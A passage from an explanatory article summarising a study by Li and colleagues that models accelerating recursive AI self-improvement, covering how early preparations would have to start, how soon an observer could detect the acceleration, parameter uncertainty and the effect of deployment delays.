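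This affects how early people would have to prepare. If a measure takes a year to put in place, work on it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it would already be too late for that.

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell such an acceleration from steady exponential growth. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming an observer who sees every improvement, knows the initial rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, and decides once, with a 5% chance of error either way.

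| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time of the decision, months | Average time left, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer can recognise the acceleration with more than half the time to the singularity remaining if the steps are small, but with less than a tenth remaining if each step is a doubling. Detecting the acceleration takes about 3.2/s^(2/3) improvements, where s is the logarithm of the factor by which each improvement speeds up the next, so acceleration one eighth as strong takes four times as many improvements to detect.

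If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the formula implies that the observer needs about 15 doublings when progress comes in doubling-sized jumps. If it comes in steps of 10%, the observer needs about 54 steps, or seven doublings. The horizon has doubled about eight times since GPT-4, so even this ideal observer might not be able to decide yet. Real observers see only the finished models and must also estimate the initial rate, which Li and colleagues think would require about 1.6 times as many improvements.

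Uncertainty about λ and β can matter more than chance. For one plausible range of the ratio λ/β, Li and colleagues calculate a 74% probability that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the solution of the smooth equation becomes infinite within 17 months in half of the cases, but takes more than five years in 15% and more than ten in 7%. A singularity is certain in all of these cases, but the average wait is infinite because a ratio barely above 1 can delay the singularity almost without limit.

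In these calculations, each improvement immediately helps with the next one. A fixed deployment delay removes the singularity, as a minimum generation time does, and leaves double-exponential growth. Li and colleagues find that with a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months.
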